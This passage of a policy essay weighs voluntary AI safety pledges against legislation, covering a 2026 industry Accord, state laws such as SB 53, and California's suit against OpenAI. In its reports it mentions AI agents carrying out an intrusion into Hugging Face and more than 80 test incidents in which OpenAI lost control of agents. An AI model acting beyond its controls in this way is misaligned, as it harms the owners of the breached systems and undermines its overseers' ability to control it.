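But these companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did. A developer that delays a model by a month to improve its safeguards may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

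AI companies also have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, can find a problem in a model but cannot punish its developer. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, which may make other companies more cooperative. Such interventions are a poor substitute for the commission, though, because AI companies cannot read the rules in advance, as nuclear operators can.

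The lack of data may be an even bigger problem. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required factories to report their emissions. They warned that "in many industries, an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". AI has no comparable public record of dangerous behavior by models. California and New York collect some incident reports, or will from January 2027, but a company may never disclose its worst test results. In the worked example, this lack of data makes an unnoticed shortfall more likely, which is the one case where the public does worse with a pledge than with a campaign.

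The chemical industry's mixed results suggest that AI pledges will work better against some dangers than others. A company whose agents break into someone else's systems faces embarrassment and lawsuits, much as it would after a factory accident, and it can afford to isolate its agents more tightly. Help with biological weapons is more like pollution, because the harm would fall on strangers and the safeguards use computing power and annoy legitimate scientists. The comparison is rough, since a developer whose model helped start a pandemic would certainly be sued. But the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive in this case, because such an attack might never happen, or investigators might never trace it to a model.

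### The positions in the dispute

The Trump administration and some of the companies treat self-regulation as an adequate response. Basu reported that on the day Trump praised the Accord's signatories for "tremendous self-policing", he also promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the business case: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." He did not say that a law would be unnecessary, but if he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to be safe. A law might then add paperwork but little safety, while Chinese developers carried on without it.

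The best reply is that customers trust a developer's safety only when they can see it. A bank choosing an AI model can compare prices and try the product, but it can't find out whether the developer ignored a warning from its own safety team. Responsible Care members also had valuable reputations, but they cleaned up no faster than their competitors. The claim about speed is also weaker for disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, since most of the largest developers already had policies to publish.

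Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees pledges as a first step and called the Accord "a start". A law can follow, as when SB 53 made the companies' voluntary safety policies compulsory. A pledge can also show which duties are practical before a legislature imposes them on everyone.

But nobody set a date for the second step. A company that says it supports legislation can spend years objecting to each bill, and it can also try to shape the law in its favor. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker in several respects than the one already under discussion. Copying a pledge into law can also preserve its weaknesses. SB 53, for example, let companies keep choosing their own danger thresholds.

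Critics of self-regulation fear that pledges will replace laws. Senator Adam Schiff came close to this position when he warned about self-regulation in social media, and so did the groups that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. Scholars of other industries share this fear. The law journal article *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* mentions the concern that voluntary programs end up "crowding out legal accountability and public regulation".

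Some critics go further and say the purpose of the pledges is to avoid a law. That is hard to prove, since companies rarely write down such a motive, and the Accord's text acknowledges that laws may follow. The motive may also matter less than these critics think. In the worked example, the public gains if companies keep their pledge, even though they made it only to avoid a law. The critics have a stronger case when they focus on what a pledge requires and who can check it.

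Adam Thierer and the nonprofit Protect Democracy worry instead that the voluntary schemes give officials too much power. Thierer warned of a "de facto licensing regime", and Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the secret rules of the June 2026 review. They fear that companies will obey requests they cannot safely refuse, under rules the public can't read and with no court to appeal to.

The administration's defenders can answer that nobody has shown that a company suffered for skipping the review. They could also cite King and Lenox's argument that voluntary programs need penalties from well-informed outsiders, since federal testers are well informed. But that argument supports pressure on companies only if the pressure depends on how safe the companies are. Because the threshold is secret, people outside the government cannot tell whether officials are punishing a dangerous model or a company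 they dislike.

### Laws and lawsuits that came anyway

Pledges and orders did not reliably stop stronger state rules in 2025 and 2026. California enacted SB 53 two years after the first White House commitments, and New York followed. Illinois legislators passed a bill that went further, five months after Trump's order against state AI laws.

State attorneys general also kept pressing Congress. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 wrote to oppose Republican leaders who wanted to use the annual defense bill to block state AI laws. The attorneys general argued that AI posed significant risks, especially to children, and that states had to be free to respond, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

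In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for much more. They wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, calling for immediate regulation of the AI industry. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarizes what they wanted:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks;
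- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- people in charge of critical safety decisions who do not have to maximize profit.

The attorneys general also insisted that Congress leave state AI rules in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal ones, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives a lower count of signatories, perhaps because attorneys general of territories or the District of Columbia signed too.

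An attorney general who dislikes regulation can easily oppose a federal ban on state laws but would find it harder to sign a demand for new rules, so the smaller number of signatures in 2026 does not mean that states had lost interest. The letter is good evidence that the earlier pledges had not satisfied these officials. By then, the five leading developers with testing agreements were all working with CAISI, and Trump's voluntary review had existed for almost two months.

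The attorneys general released their letter on September 24, five days before the companies signed the Accord, so it can't show whether the Accord reduced the demand for a law. The Accord met few of their requests, because it requires neither federal oversight of testing nor public findings.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was not satisfied by the Accord either. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, the day after the signing, and on November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

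Bonta relied on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. He argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

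OpenAI's promises are part of the case against it. Bonta says its statements about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If he proves this, it will be a good example of a company delivering less than people thought it had promised. It would also show why the shortfall is hard to notice, since the larger number came out only through a state with the legal power to demand information.

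OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents act against instructions. The claim of being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer. But it is a weak defense against the deception charge, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own practices.

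The financial penalties may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted the number of people misled instead, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most, because it could impose on one company the kind of safety duty that SB 53 left out.

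The case therefore gives mixed evidence on whether pledges hold back stronger rules. The pledges did not stop California from acting, and they may have made OpenAI easier to sue. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over claims about ChatGPT's safety, and eight more states did so in October. But Bonta had to use general laws written long before frontier AI, in a case that could take years. A safety statute that covered the break-in would have given him a simpler claim and made OpenAI's duties clear in advance.

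Four days before Bonta filed his suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

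The nonprofits are suing every signatory of the Accord except Nvidia, so the pact did not placate them. Their case is probably weaker than Bonta's. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and resources, but a judge may still hesitate to use a general consumer statute to halt an entire line of research when no legislature has been willing to enact such a halt.

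### Bills that became weaker

State bills that legislators dropped or weakened are the most obvious place to look for evidence that pledges or orders held back stronger rules. A weaker bill is not enough by itself, because sponsors trade away provisions for many reasons, including cost, poor drafting and objections from their own party. A convincing case also needs a document that names the pledge or the federal threat as the reason, such as a governor's veto message, a committee report or a sponsor's statement.

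Trump's December 2025 order probably does not explain why Governor Kathy Hochul demanded changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act that same month. Her stated complaint was that the bill was vague, and she modeled her changes on a California law that the White House also disliked. If she had wanted to avoid a federal lawsuit, vetoing the bill would have been safer.

Company pledges may have influenced New York indirectly, through the California law. If companies had never written safety policies, legislators might have drafted tougher duties, or they might have failed to agree on anything. Failure to agree is quite plausible, because California's earlier attempt at a stricter law ended in a veto.

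Colorado is a better example of federal pressure. A lawsuit that the Justice Department joined probably hurried legislators into replacing the state's AI law with a lighter one. But they already wanted to change the law, and it dealt with algorithmic discrimination, so the case is weak evidence about frontier safety laws.

The order may have had its largest effect on bills that were never introduced. If the threat to broadband money discouraged legislators in rural states from introducing AI bills, there would be no vote or veto message to show it. Counting the laws that passed will therefore tend to understate how much the order held back stronger rules.

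The administration's preference for pledges over regulation is better documented than the pledges' effect on Congress. Vance said openly that the administration preferred cooperation to regulation, and the White House task force on the Accord reportedly discussed no new laws at its first meeting. This does not show that Congress would have passed a bill without the pledges, and members of Congress proposed some of their strictest measures after the Accord.

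### Why the dates cannot settle the question

On September 29, the day of the Accord, one senator's objection reportedly stopped a bill that would have required safety reviews. The shared date is weak evidence that the pledge stopped the bill, because the sponsors needed every senator's consent, and a senator who opposed AI regulation would probably have objected a month earlier too.

Lawsuits and bills multiplied after the Accord, but the July break-in is a more likely cause than the Accord itself. The break-in alarmed the attorneys general and members of Congress, and it also gave the companies a reason to promise better controls. The timing is therefore weak evidence that pledges encourage regulation.

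The threat of a law can also lead companies to make pledges, as Maxwell and colleagues found with toxic emissions. Companies then make their largest promises when legislators are closest to acting. If a pledge slightly weakens a strong push for a law, more laws may still pass that year than in a calm year without a pledge. Comparing the two years would then make it seem that the pledge had not held back legislation when it had.

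A binding law may also have been out of reach from the start. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes agreements in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. He argues that governments may turn to these weak agreements when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. This fits Washington in 2026 fairly well. Trump opposed a new AI regulator, and most Senate bills needed 60 votes, while an accord needed only the signatures of willing companies. On this account, a law would not have passed even without the pledge.

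Better evidence would come from comparing states that faced different amounts of pressure. Trump's December 2025 order threatened every state, but some had much more broadband money at stake than others. Researchers could count the AI bills introduced before and after the order in states with similar politics and see whether the number fell more where more money was at stake. They would have to account for rural states, which also tend to be Republican and may have written fewer AI laws anyway. Interviews with legislators, and any emails obtained through public records requests, could then show whether the money was the reason.

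A version of the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues would help show whether the pledges hold back stronger rules. Researchers could randomly assign state legislators to three groups and describe the same AI bill to each. They could tell the second group about the Accord, and tell the third group about the Accord and also that the companies choose their own auditors and need not publish the results. If support for the bill were lower in the second group than in the other two, the Accord would be holding back a law mainly because legislators overestimate what the Accord requires.
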